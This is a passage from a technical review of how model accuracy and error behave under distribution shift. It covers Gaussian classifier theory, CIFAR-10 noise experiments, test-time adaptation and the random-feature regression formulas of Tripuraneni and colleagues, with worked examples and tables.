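For either value, the classifier with the higher ID accuracy does much worse after the shift. In the simulation, which used 100 to 2,000 training examples, the logistic and ridge regression models with high shifted accuracy were again the ones with stronger penalties on squared weights. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights did not help. *Accuracy on the wrong line* derives a negative relation from a different cause. Label noise leads models to put weight on nuisance features, and the shift then moves those features in the direction opposite to the weights.

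The wildlife photographs show a loosely similar pattern. Fine-tuned models with weight decay, the neural-network counterpart of the ridge penalty, seemed to lie above the line of those without it. However, the models that performed best both in distribution and under shift used no weight decay.

### The noise test on CIFAR-10

Under the scale-shift condition, if noise breaks the trend on CIFAR-10 because it changes the shape of the covariance, then noise with the same covariance as the images should preserve it. Miller and colleagues evaluated one collection of CIFAR-10 models on two noisy versions of the test set. One had independent noise in every pixel, and the other had noise of similar magnitude whose covariance matched that of the CIFAR-10 images. The R² of the linear fit was 0.44 with independent noise and 0.93 with matched noise. Baek and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022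 with networks from the same collection and found that the rate at which pairs of models agree also follows a line more closely under matched noise.

This is good evidence that the covariance of a shift matters, because the theory predicted the direction of the effect before the experiment. It is weaker evidence for the mechanism, because the formula covers classifiers that are linear in their inputs, and deep networks are not linear in pixels. The derivation therefore does not imply that a network should respond to pixel covariance this way.

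*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) suggests another explanation. Natural images are concentrated in low spatial frequencies (broad patches of light and dark), while independent pixel noise is spread evenly over all frequencies. Ordinarily trained networks are highly sensitive to perturbations in all but the lowest frequencies, and training with noisy images greatly reduces their sensitivity at high frequencies. Matched noise, like the images, lies mostly in the low frequencies, and it may give a better fit because the models differ less in their sensitivity to it. The two explanations overlap, since the low frequencies are also the directions in which images vary most, and the experiment does not separate them.

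Shifts of equal magnitude can also differ in difficulty. If matched noise lowers accuracy less than another shift of the same magnitude, the points lie closer to the diagonal and have less room to scatter.

The matched noise is only approximately a scale shift, even for linear classifiers, because its covariance is computed from all the images together and so includes the differences between class averages. In the two-class model this covariance is Σ + μμᵀ. Adding noise with s² times this covariance changes an ID probit value t to t/√(1 + s² + s²t²). The result depends only on t, so all linear classifiers still lie on one curve, but the curve flattens at high accuracy. With s² = 1, probit values of 1 and 2 become 0.58 and 0.82.

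Other results do not fit a simple account based on pixel covariance. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain why artificial fog preserves the linear trend while noise destroys it. They also found that each corruption gives a more linear trend on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, although both datasets consist of natural images with unequal variances.

### Testing the condition where networks are linear

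The last layer of a classification network is a linear classifier on the features that the earlier layers compute, so the formula can apply to it if those features behave like Gaussian data.

Evidence from language models suggests that the Gaussian assumption is often reasonable. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) trained linear probes, which are linear classifiers on a model's internal activations. Using three language models and 24 datasets, they tested how well probes trained on one dataset worked on others. They measured performance by the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The Gaussian formula predicted this probability from the means and covariances of the new data, with no free parameters. The formula requires only that each class look Gaussian along the probe's direction,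 which was largely the case.

The cosine between a probe and one trained on the new data predicted performance well only when Ying and colleagues weighted it by the covariance of the new data. The weighted cosine had an R² of at least 0.93 in every condition, while the ordinary cosine had an R² of 0.44 in the main experiment and 0.06 in the worst case. These results support the accuracy formula, but they do not test whether ID and shifted accuracy fall on a line.

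In 2025, Baek and colleagues tested for a linear trend among linear classifiers trained on the features of a single pretrained image model, CLIP. They evaluated the classifiers on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian pixel noise. The linear fit between in-distribution and shifted accuracy had an R² of 0.93, although this type of noise gives a poor fit across different networks. Sharing one set of features evidently removes much of the scatter.

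In *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) directly checked the scale-shift condition for networks trained on CIFAR-10. They used cosine similarity to compare the class means and covariances of the last-layer inputs on clean images with those on images with Gaussian noise. A similarity of 1 means that only the scale has changed. They repeated the comparison after test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained network using unlabeled test inputs. The simplest method, BN_Adapt, only recomputes the averages and variances in the network's normalization layers. Another, TENT, also tunes those layers to make the predictions more confident.

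| | Similarity of means | Similarity of covariances | Predicted slope α/γ | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.69 | 0.75 | – | – |
| BN_Adapt | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.751 | 0.758 |
| TENT | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.753 | 0.778 |

BN_Adapt raised the R² for accuracy from below 0.4 to 0.99, and the slope matched the ratio that Kim and colleagues estimated from the features. TENT also raised the R² for accuracy to 0.97 on Camelyon17, the tumor-detection task without a clear trend. On ImageNet with another kind of noise, the adapted models still lost about 40 percentage points of accuracy but stayed on a tight line, so smaller accuracy losses alone don't explain the improvement.

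The covariance similarities can be high even when the low-variance directions change substantially, because the largest variances dominate them. In the two-dimensional example, the covariances before and after adding noise have a cosine similarity of 0.96, but the slope ranges from 0.5 to 0.76 across classifiers. In the 500-dimensional simulation with an added variance of 1/8, the similarity exceeds 0.999, but the best ID classifier's accuracy drops from 99.3% to 71.8%. A similarity of 0.97 therefore does not establish that the shift is close to a scale shift in the low-variance directions. The agreement between predicted and fitted slopes is stronger evidence.

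Kim and colleagues also compared networks with different architectures, and each network computes its own features. The scale-shift result guarantees a common slope only for classifiers that use the same features. For different networks to lie on one line, the ratio α/γ must also be nearly equal across their feature spaces. The estimated ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.075 across architectures under BN_Adapt, and the Gaussian model does not explain why they are so similar.

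## 2021: The exact error of random-feature regression under covariate shift

*Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) derives explicit formulas for the ID error and the shifted error of a random-feature model in the proportional limit. The formulas predict how well a model of a given size, trained on a given amount of data, will do. The Gaussian theorem of Miller and colleagues does not predict this, because it takes a trained classifier as given and compares its accuracy before and after the shift. The task is regression, so error means the average squared difference between prediction and target, plotted on ordinary axes.

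A shorter conference version, *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, covers only shifts that leave the average variance of the inputs unchanged. Laguerre, who reviewed the literature in *Is sophistication a panacea?* (October 2026), knew of only one other study of random-feature ridge regression on shifted data, by Hao and colleagues (2024).

### The setting

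The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero. Their covariance matrix is Σ in the training data and Σ* after the shift. An input x with d coordinates has the label

y = b·x/√d + ε,

where the d entries of b are independent standard normal variables and ε is label noise with variance σ_ε². The vector b stays the same after the shift, so this is a covariate shift. Because b is random, the target does not favor any direction of the input. The error formulas compare predictions with the noise-free label b·x/√d.

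Each of the model's N hidden units computes one random feature, g(w·x/√d), where w is a vector of random weights and g is a nonlinear activation function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Ridge regression on n examples fits the output weights. In the ridgeless limit with N > n, it selects the smallest output weights that reproduce the training labels exactly.

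Tripuraneni and colleagues assume a linear target, but they note that many nonlinear targets lead to the same behavior. In the proportional limit, the model can learn only the linear part of a target. A general quadratic function of the input, for example, has about d²/2 coefficients, far too many to estimate when n is only proportional to d.

The assumption that b stays the same matters more. Laguerre studies the opposite case, in which the relation between inputs and labels drifts, as it does between economic indicators and stock returns. Drift raises the signal-to-noise ratio that a random-feature model needs to beat a constant forecast of zero.

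Each principal direction of the training data has a training eigenvalue ℓ, the variance of the training data along it, and an overlap r, the variance of the shifted data along it. The pairs (ℓ, r) form the joint spectrum, and the limiting errors depend on the covariance matrices Σ and Σ* only through it. The eigenvalues of each matrix alone would not be enough. For example, if the training data has variances 2 and 1/2 along two directions and the shift swaps them, both matrices have the same eigenvalues even though the shift is large. In the formulas below, avg[…] is the average over all d directions.

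### Ordinary least squares

The effect of a shift is easiest to see without the random layer, when ordinary least squares fits a linear model directly to the inputs and there are more examples than coordinates.

1. The fitted weights equal the true weights plus an error caused by label noise. Averaged over training sets, the squared error of the weight along a direction with training variance ℓ is σ_ε²/((n − d − 1)ℓ).
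2. On shifted data, this weight error adds r times its square to the squared prediction error.
3. Summing over the d directions gives a shifted error of σ_ε² · d/(n − d − 1) · avg[r/ℓ].

In the proportional limit, with φ = d/n below 1, the result becomes

shifted error = σ_ε² · φ/(1 − φ) · avg[r/ℓ].

Without a shift, r equals ℓ in every direction and the average is 1, so the shift multiplies the error by avg[r/ℓ]. The estimated weights are poor along directions in which the training data hardly varies. This does no harm in distribution, where the inputs also hardly vary along those directions, but it increases the error when the shifted data varies more along them.

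Label noise is the only source of error in this case. When σ_ε² = 0, least squares recovers b exactly, so its error is zero under any covariate shift.

### Ordering shifts from easy to hard

Tripuraneni and colleagues turn this observation into an ordering of shifts, their Definition 4.1. Let r₁ and r₂ be the overlaps of two shifts of the same training data. The second shift is harder than the first if

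- the ratio r₁/r₂ never decreases as ℓ increases, and
- avg[r₂] is at least as large as avg[r₁].

If several directions share the same ℓ, their average overlap replaces r. A shift is hard if it is harder than the unshifted case, and easy if the unshifted case is harder. When the average variance stays the same, r/ℓ never increases with ℓ under a hard shift, so the shift moves variance toward directions where the training data varied little.

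For least squares, a harder shift always gives at least as large an error. Since r₁/r₂ never decreases with ℓ, there is a value ℓ₀ such that r₂ ≥ r₁ in directions below it and r₂ ≤ r₁ in directions above it. The factor 1/ℓ is larger than 1/ℓ₀ in the first group and smaller in the second. The product (r₂ − r₁)(1/ℓ − 1/ℓ₀) is therefore never negative, and averaging it gives

avg[r₂/ℓ] − avg[r₁/ℓ] ≥ (avg[r₂] − avg[r₁])/ℓ₀ ≥ 0.

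If r₂ ≥ r₁ in every direction, the result follows immediately without ℓ₀. The argument uses only that 1/ℓ is positive and decreases with ℓ, so it also works for any other factor with these properties.

Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate the order with a family of shifts in which the training data has only two eigenvalues, a and 1/a, with a > 1. A share 1/(a + 1) of the directions has the large one and the rest have the small one, so the average is 1. This imitates real datasets, which often have a few large eigenvalues and many small ones. After the shift, r is proportional to ℓ^p, rescaled so that its average is also 1. An exponent p of 1 means no shift, smaller values give harder shifts and larger values give easier ones. For a = 2, a third of the directions have ℓ = 2 and two thirds have ℓ = 1/2:

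| Exponent p | r where ℓ = 2 | r where ℓ = 1/2 | Least-squares error relative to no shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy) | 2.67 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1 (no shift) | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 (hard) | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| −1 (harder) | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.83 |

The order is only partial, so some pairs of shifts are unranked. In one of the paper's examples, the training data has variances 0.6, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04, each in a quarter of the directions. Shift A changes these to 0.04, 0.12, 0.6 and 0.24, and shift B changes them to 0.24, 0.04, 0.12 and 0.6. The ratios of A to B are 1/6, 3, 5 and 2/5. They increase as the training variance falls until the last one, which drops, so the two shifts are incomparable.

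Whether A or B causes the larger error then depends on the model, and their error curves cross as the number of hidden units changes. Suppose one model has learned only the strongest direction and another has learned all but the weakest. The first does worse under A, which leaves only 0.04 of the variance in the strongest direction, compared with 0.24 under B. The second does worse under B, which puts 0.6 of the variance in the weakest direction, compared with 0.24 under A.

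### Replacing each feature with a linear part and noise

The nonlinear activation function makes the random-feature model harder to analyze than least squares. The solution is to replace each feature with a simpler random variable that leads to the same error. The ReLU shows how this works, because it has an exact decomposition:

ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

The input to a hidden unit is z = w·x/√d, which in high dimension is approximately normal with variance s = avg[ℓ], the scale of the data. The first part of the ReLU, z/2, is linear in z, and the second part, |z|/2, is uncorrelated with z because |z| is the same for z and −z. The second part still depends on z, but in the proportional limit the model's error is the same as if |z|/2 were a constant plus independent Gaussian noise, drawn afresh for every example and every hidden unit. The constant has no effect on the limiting error.

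This replacement is called Gaussian equivalence. A rough explanation is that |z| depends on the input mainly through products of two or more coordinates. Pairs alone give about d²/2 products, and a model trained on a number of examples proportional to d cannot learn to use them.

The same decomposition works for other activation functions. The linear part is the best linear fit to g(z), and the noise has the variance that remains. Three constants describe the result:

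- ρ is the squared slope of the linear part, (E[z·g(z)]/s)², where E denotes the expected value.
- ω is the variance of the noise divided by ρ, which equals Var[g(z)]/ρ − s. It measures how noisy the features are relative to their linear signal.
- ξ is the slope of the linear part on shifted inputs divided by its slope on training inputs.

For the ReLU, the slope is 1/2, so ρ = 1/4. At unit scale, |z| has variance 1 − 2/π, and the noise |z|/2 has a quarter of that variance. Dividing the noise variance by ρ gives ω = 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36.

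The constant ξ differs from 1 only if the shift changes the scale of the data. For the ReLU, ξ stays at 1 even then, because multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. But for the activation function z·exp(−z²), ρ = 1/(1 + 2s)³, and a shift that reduces the average variance from 1 to 1/4 increases the slope by a factor of about 2.8. Tripuraneni and colleagues argue that the scales are usually equal in practice, since developers commonly standardize their data and many networks contain normalization layers.

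The noise in the features also acts like a ridge penalty during training, as the noisy inputs do in the two-dimensional Gaussian example. With infinitely many hidden units and equal scales, the ridgeless random-feature model has exactly the same error as linear ridge regression on the inputs with a penalty constant of ω.

Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* that earlier work has established Gaussian equivalence for random-feature models in the proportional limit. They also show that it can fail with more data. When n and N grow in proportion to d² and the target depends on only a few directions of the input, the Gaussian model predicts the wrong error if either the training or the test loss is not squared error. Adding a few non-Gaussian components corrects the prediction. This failure does not affect the formulas of Tripuraneni and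 colleagues, which use squared error throughout and stay within the proportional limit. It would matter for similar formulas for classification accuracy on larger datasets, because classification error is not a squared loss.

### The ridgeless error

The limiting error depends on how much of the target the model learns in each direction. Let

u = φ/(φ + xℓ),

where x is a positive number that is the same for all directions. Averaged over training sets, label noise and random first layers, the model's predictions contain a share 1 − u of the target's weight along a direction with training variance ℓ, and miss the share u. The missed share is smaller where the training data varied more.

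For an overparameterized model (N > n) in the ridgeless limit, with equal scales before and after the shift, the number x solves

x = 1/(ω + avg[ℓu]).

Corollary 5.1 of Tripuraneni and colleagues, slightly rearranged, then gives the shifted error as the sum of two parts:

bias = avg[r u²]

variance = F₁ · avg[r u(1 − u)] + n/(N − n) · F₂ · (ω + avg[r u]),

with

F₁ = (σ_ε² + avg[ℓu²]) / (ω + avg[ℓu²]) and F₂ = (σ_ε² + avg[ℓu]) / (ω + avg[ℓu]).

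The bias is the squared difference between the average prediction and the target. The variance measures how much predictions vary around their average across random draws of the training examples, label noise and first layer. The ID error follows from the same formulas with r = ℓ. The overlaps r appear only in the three averages outside F₁ and F₂. Everything else, including x, depends on the training data and the model but not on the shift.

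The equation for x has x on both sides, because u depends on it. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that it has exactly one positive solution, which they find by repeated substitution. Take the two-eigenvalue data with a = 2, the ReLU and twice as many examples as coordinates, so that φ = 1/2:

1. Start with x = 1. The missed shares are u = 0.5/(0.5 + 2) = 0.2 where ℓ = 2 and u = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 where ℓ = 1/2.
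2. The average of ℓu is (1/3)(2)(0.2) + (2/3)(0.5)(0.5) = 0.3.
3. The new value of x is 1/(0.363 + 0.3) = 1.51.
4. Repeating these steps gives 1.69, 1.75 and 1.76, and the values settle at 1.765.

At the solution, the average prediction misses 12% of the target's weight in the strong directions and 36% in the weak ones. With a label-noise variance of 0.1 and twice as many hidden units as examples, the formulas give the following errors:

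| Exponent p | Bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy) | 0.028 | 0.320 | 0.348 |
| 1 (no shift) | 0.054 | 0.358 | 0.412 |
| 0 (hard) | 0.092 | 0.416 | 0.508 |
| −1 (harder) | 0.118 | 0.454 | 0.572 |

A model that always predicted zero would have an error of 1 in all four cases. Ordinary least squares would do better than the random-feature model, with errors between 0.067 and 0.183, because the target is linear and the random layer only adds noise. The random-feature model is still useful to theorists because they can vary its width without changing the data.

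For models with fewer hidden units than examples, the numerator in the equation for x is N/n instead of 1. The bias formula stays the same, and the variance becomes

N/(n − N) · F₂ · (ω + avg[r u]) + ψq/(1 − ψq) · (ω + avg[r u²]),

where ψ = d/N and q = avg[(1 − u)²]. In both regimes the variance grows without limit as N approaches n. A model with N = n has just enough weights to fit the training labels, noise included, and the fit is extremely unstable.

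If the shift changes the scale of the data, the bias becomes avg[r(1 − ξ + ξu)²] and the variance gains a factor of ξ². Where ω is added to an average that contains r, ω takes its value at the shifted scale.

### When a harder shift raises the error

Tripuraneni and colleagues show in Proposition 5.1 that, with equal scales, a harder shift never gives a smaller bias, whatever the ridge penalty. It also never gives a smaller total error if the label noise variance σ_ε² is at most ω. For the ReLU at unit scale, this condition allows a noise variance of up to 0.36, compared with a variance of 1 for the noise-free labels.

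In the ridgeless, overparameterized case, the result follows from the formulas. Apart from a term that does not depend on the shift, the total error is the average of r times the factor

u² + F₁ u(1 − u) + n/(N − n) · F₂ u.

If σ_ε² ≤ ω, then F₁ is at most 1 and this factor increases with u. Since u decreases as ℓ increases, the factor decreases with ℓ, as 1/ℓ does for least squares, so the same argument applies.

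Large label noise can reverse the order. The term u(1 − u) is greatest in directions that the model has half learned and close to zero in directions that it ignores, where it misses the target but does not pick up label noise. An easy shift puts more variance on the learned directions, and with enough label noise the learned weights add more error than they remove.

Tripuraneni and colleagues demonstrate the reversal with a = 4, four times as many coordinates as examples and 16 times as many hidden units as examples. They used a negligible ridge penalty of 0.0001. In the ridgeless limit, the formulas give these values for a ReLU network:

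| Label-noise variance | Shift | Bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Hard (p = −2) | 0.88 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | Easy (p = 2) | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Hard (p = −2) | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.65 |
| 4 | Easy (p = 2) | 0.24 | 1.76 | 2.00 |

The easy shift has the larger variance at both noise levels. Its much smaller bias outweighs this when there is little noise, but not when the noise variance is 4.

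The condition σ_ε² ≤ ω is sufficient but far from necessary. In this example, the formulas give all shifts in the family the same error at a noise variance of about 2.5, nearly seven times ω, and the order reverses only above that. At such noise levels, the model has overfitted its labels so badly that it does worse than one that always predicts zero. When Tripuraneni and colleagues chose the best ridge penalty for each shift, the total error at both noise levels again decreased as the shifts became easier.

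For incomparable shifts, they prove upper and lower bounds under the same conditions of equal scales and small label noise. One consequence is that the ratio of shifted error to ID error lies between the smallest and largest values of r/ℓ. For the shift with p = 0 in the earlier example, those values are 0.5 and 2, and the actual ratio is 0.508/0.412, or 1.23.

Changes of scale require further conditions. If ξ is greater than 1, the features respond more strongly to shifted inputs than to training inputs, and the average prediction can overshoot the target. Tripuraneni and colleagues give an example with the activation function z·exp(−z²) and a shift that reduces the average variance from 1 to 1/4. In this example, both the bias and the total error can increase as the shift becomes easier, even with the best ridge penalty.

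### How well the formulas match simulations

The formulas are exact only when d, n and N are infinite, so Tripuraneni and colleagues compared them with simulations of finite models. The main comparison used 512 input coordinates, 1,024 training examples, ReLU activations, the two-eigenvalue data with a = 2, a label-noise variance of 0.1 and a ridge penalty of 0.001. For this nonzero penalty they used their more general Theorem 5.1, which reduces to Corollary 5.1 as the penalty goes to zero.

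Tripuraneni and colleagues varied the network's width for one hard shift (p = 1/2) and one easy shift (p = 2), and varied p from −3 to 3 for networks with 256 and 4,096 hidden units. The simulated bias, variance and total error lay close to the predicted curves, including the peak in the variance near N = n. They call the agreement excellent but do not report a numerical measure. The simulated data came from the same Gaussian model as the formulas, so the comparison shows that 512 coordinates are enough for the limit to be accurate, but it does not test whether the assumptions hold for real data.

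They checked the two exceptional cases in the same way. A simulation with 256 coordinates reproduced the crossing error curves of the incomparable shifts. For the reversal under large label noise, they used 4,096 coordinates, which at the stated ratios means 1,024 examples and 16,384 hidden units. The simulated error again increased as the shifts became easier.

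## 2021: Why wider random-feature models move along a line

The ridgeless error formulas give the exact ID and shifted errors of a network of any width. For overparameterized networks, these two errors are linearly related as the width varies. Tripuraneni and colleagues state this as Proposition 5.6, which follows from the formulas in a few lines of algebra.

### Deriving the line

Suppose that the shift leaves the average variance of the inputs unchanged.

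1. The number x, which determines the missed shares u, solves x = 1/(ω + avg[ℓu]) whenever N is greater than n. The width N does not appear in this equation. All overparameterized networks therefore have the same x, the same missed shares, the same bias and the same factors F₁ and F₂.
2. The width enters the variance only through the ratio t = n/(N − n), which equals ψ/(φ − ψ). This ratio grows without limit as N approaches n and falls to zero as N goes to infinity.
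3. Let A be the ID error of an infinitely wide network and A* its shifted error. For any other overparameterized width,

   ID error = A + t · F₂ · (ω + avg[ℓu])

   shifted error = A* + t · F₂ · (ω + avg[ru]).

4. Solving the first equation for t and substituting the result into the second gives

   shifted error = E₀ + slope × ID error,

with

slope = (ω + avg[ru]) / (ω + avg[ℓu]) and E₀ = A* − slope × A.

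A network with more features than examples already fits every training label, and the number of examples limits how much of the target its average prediction captures. Adding features leaves that average unchanged and only makes individual networks vary less around it. This part of the variance shrinks by the same factor on both distributions.

The networks lie on only part of the line. The lower end of that part is the point (A, A*), and widening a network never moves it past that point.

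The slope is at least 1 for a hard shift and at most 1 for an easy shift. This follows from the argument used to order the least-squares errors, because u, like 1/ℓ, is positive and decreases with ℓ. A hard shift moves variance toward directions with a large u, so avg[ru] is at least avg[ℓu].

The Gaussian theorem of Miller and colleagues gives the opposite rule, that the slope is below 1 when the shifted data is harder. This does not contradict Proposition 5.6, because the theorem is about accuracies on probit axes, while the proposition is about squared errors on ordinary axes.

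### A worked example

Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate the proposition with two-eigenvalue data in which a = 3. A quarter of the directions have variance 3 and the rest have variance 1/3, so the average is 1. The networks use the ReLU, for which ω is 0.363. There are twice as many examples as coordinates (φ = 0.5), and the label noise has variance 0.01.

Starting from x = 1, repeated substitution gives 1.61, 1.80, 1.85 and 1.86, and the values settle at 1.864. The average prediction then misses 8% of the target's weight in the strong directions and 45% in the weak ones. This gives avg[ℓu] = 0.173, so the denominator of the slope is 0.363 + 0.173 = 0.536. Only the numerator depends on the shift:

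| Exponent p | r where ℓ = 3 | r where ℓ = 1/3 | avg[ru] | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/2 (hard) | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.409 | 0.773/0.536 = 1.44 |
| 1 (no shift) | 3.00 | 0.33 | 0.173 | 1 |
| 2 (easy) | 3.86 | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.458/0.536 = 0.85 |

The complete formulas also give the position of each network on the line:

| Width N/n | t | ID error | Error after the hard shift | Gap | Error after the easy shift |
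|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 4 | 0.805 | 1.270 | 0.465 | 0.652 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.256 | 0.479 | 0.223 | 0.183 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.119 | 0.281 | 0.162 | 0.065 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0.073 | 0.215 | 0.142 | 0.026 |

Between any two rows, the error after the hard shift changes by 1.44 times as much as the ID error. The line for this shift is

shifted error = 0.110 + 1.44 × ID error.

### What a larger width improves

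In the example, widening the network lowers the ID error, the shifted error and the gap between them. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove three propositions about these effects, each with its own conditions.

Proposition 5.3 shows that the bias never rises as the network widens if ξ is at most 1. This condition means that the features respond no more strongly to shifted inputs than to training inputs. The result holds for any ridge penalty and for networks with fewer features than examples. In the ridgeless, overparameterized case, the bias stays constant.

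Proposition 5.4 shows that, in the ridgeless limit, the variance never increases with width once N exceeds n, for any ξ. This follows from the derivation above, because t decreases with width and every factor multiplying it is positive. The proof does not cover a nonzero ridge penalty, but numerical results suggest that the variance behaves the same way there.

Proposition 5.5 states that, in the ridgeless, overparameterized case with equal scales, the gap between the errors under a harder and an easier shift (harder minus easier) never increases with width. When the comparison is with unshifted data, the width-dependent part of the gap is t · F₂ · (avg[ru] − avg[ℓu]), which is nonnegative for a hard shift. If the scales differ, the proposition also requires that the variance of the features be at least as large under the harder shift, and that the linear part of this variance grow by no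 larger a factor than the total variance.

With a ridge penalty, a change of scale can reverse the benefit of width. Tripuraneni and colleagues used a penalty of 0.1 in the earlier example with the activation function z·exp(−z²), for which ξ is about 2.8. At large widths, both the bias and the total shifted error rise as the network grows. Choosing the best penalty for the shifted data at each width removes the rise.

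Proposition 5.5 still holds under heavy label noise, but the gap can become negative. In the earlier example with a noise variance of 4, the hard shift gives a higher error than no shift close to N = n, because the slope exceeds 1 and t is very large. With 16 features per example, it gives a lower error. The gap therefore falls from positive to negative as the network widens.

Whether wide networks are more robust also depends on how one measures robustness. As the network in the table widens, the gap between shifted and ID error under the hard shift falls from 0.465 to 0.142, but the ratio of shifted error to ID error rises from 1.6 to 2.9. The ratio rises because the intercept E₀ is positive and makes up a growing share of the shifted error as the ID error falls. The intercept is never negative for a hard shift with equal scales and a label-noise variance of at most ω. Under these conditions,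 A* is at least slope × A because poorly learned directions count for relatively more in the error of an infinitely wide network than in the slope. Widening the network therefore never lowers the ratio, even though it narrows the gap.

All the networks lie on the same line, so their residuals are zero. The smaller gap therefore also doesn't show robustness beyond what ID error predicts, which agrees with the *CNS-Bench* results on model size.

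Greater width also helps in choosing a ridge penalty. In general, the penalty that minimizes the ID error differs from the one that minimizes the shifted error, and a developer without labeled shifted data can find only the first. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that the two coincide for infinitely wide networks if the scales are equal. The best penalty is then ρ(σ_ε² − ω) for every shift. For the ReLU at unit scale with a label-noise variance of 1, it is 0.16. If that variance is smaller than ω, the best penalty is negative, because the noise in the features already regularizes the model too much.

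### What the slope depends on

The slope formula contains neither the width nor the label noise, but the label noise affects the intercept. In the example, raising its variance from 0.01 to 0.1 raises E₀ from 0.110 to 0.123, so networks trained on noisier labels lie on a parallel line slightly above the first.

The activation function remains in the slope through ω, which enters the formula directly and also affects x. For the hard shift in the example, the formula gives these slopes:

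| Activation function | ω | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| sin(z) | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| ReLU | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| z·exp(−z²) | 1.41 | 1.18 |

The three kinds of network are trained on the same data and tested under the same shift, but each kind has its own line. In this example, noisier features bring the slope closer to 1 because the noise contributes equally to both errors.

The number of training examples per coordinate, n/d = 1/φ, also remains:

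| Examples per coordinate | φ | Slope for the hard shift (ReLU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.47 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.15 |

The shift moves variance between directions. This hardly matters when the network has seen very few examples and learned almost nothing in any direction, or when it has seen very many and learned nearly everything in every direction. The slope is steepest in between, where the network has learned the strong directions but not the weak ones.

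This dependence conflicts with the experiments of Miller and colleagues. Their CIFAR-10 models stayed on one line as the training set size, and therefore φ, varied 80-fold. The result also held on four other shifts, including CIFAR-10 with fog and the satellite images.

In the theory, more training data improves robustness beyond what the line predicts, whereas in the experiments it only moved models along the line. For example, a network with 500 coordinates, 5,000 ReLU features and 1,000 training examples has a predicted ID error of 0.119 and a predicted error of 0.281 after the hard shift. Doubling the training set lowers these to 0.090 and 0.159. Widening the network to about 12,000 features with the original 1,000 examples also lowers the ID error to 0.090, but the shifted error is then 0.239, which is 0.08 higher than with the doubled training set.

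The Gaussian theorem reproduces the observation about training set size, but Proposition 5.6 does not. This conflict does not strictly refute the proposition, because the experiments measured accuracy on probit axes and the formula concerns squared error. The proposition explains one way of moving along a line, which is widening the network with the data and activation function fixed.

### When the slope belongs to the shift alone

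For ReLU networks, a rearrangement of the formula separates the influence of the shift from that of the model. Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, note that ω for the ReLU equals 1 − 2/π times the average variance of the inputs, while ρ is 1/4 at every scale. Substituting this value for the training data and for the shifted data gives

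slope = avg[r(u + 1 − 2/π)] / avg[ℓ(u + 1 − 2/π)].

The slope is a weighted average of the ratios r/ℓ, with weights ℓ(u + 1 − 2/π). The ratios describe the shift, and the model affects only the weights. In the example, the hard shift has r/ℓ = 0.13 in the strong directions and 3.6 in the weak ones. With weights of 62% and 38%, the slope is again 1.44. Doubling the training set changes the weights to 66% and 34% and the slope to 1.31.

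If r/ℓ has the same value c in every direction, the weights do not matter and the slope is exactly c, whatever the width, label noise or number of examples. Such a shift multiplies the covariance matrix by c, which means multiplying every input by √c.

The result also has an elementary proof. A ReLU's output scales with its input, so multiplying the inputs by √c multiplies both the network's predictions and the noise-free labels b·x/√d by √c. This multiplies their differences by √c and the squared errors by c. If the shift doubles every input, for example, then c = 4 and all squared errors quadruple. The argument applies to each trained network separately, so it needs neither the proportional limit nor a vanishing ridge penalty, and it shows that the intercept is zero. It also works for a linear activation function.

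Other activation functions do not preserve this simplicity. With unequal scales, the general slope formula is

slope = ξ² (ω* + avg[ru]) / (ω + avg[ℓu]),

where ω* is the value of ω at the shifted scale. Suppose that a shift divides every variance in the example by four. ReLU networks then have a slope of 0.25. For z·exp(−z²), the formula gives 0.62, and doubling the training set lowers this to 0.51. A pure rescaling therefore determines the slope by itself only if the activation function also scales in a simple way.

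The requirement that r/ℓ be constant resembles the scale-shift condition for Gaussian classifiers, but the slope differs. Multiplying all inputs by a constant scales the class mean and the noise equally, so every linear classifier keeps the same accuracy and the slope on probit axes is 1. In regression, the targets and the errors both grow with the inputs.

### The comparison with ImageNet

As evidence from real data, Tripuraneni and colleagues plot ImageNet accuracies from Recht and colleagues (2019) and Taori and colleagues (2020). They use two variants of ImageNetV2. The hard shift consists of grayscale images, and the easy shift, called TopImages, consists of images whose labels human annotators strongly agreed on.

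In the conference version of the paper, Tripuraneni and colleagues report fitted slopes of 1.37 for the grayscale images and 0.95 for TopImages. Beside these fits they plot the theoretical lines for the two-eigenvalue data, which have slopes of 1.44 for an exponent of −1/2 and 0.90 for an exponent of 1.5. They call the similarity of the two plots "striking".

The close numerical match is weak evidence because nothing in the theoretical plot comes from ImageNet. Tripuraneni and colleagues chose the eigenvalues, the exponents, the activation function and φ for illustration, and other choices would have given other slopes. The theory predicts only that the slope lies above 1 for a hard shift and below 1 for an easy one. The two datasets agree with this prediction if they are correctly classified as hard and easy under the definition.

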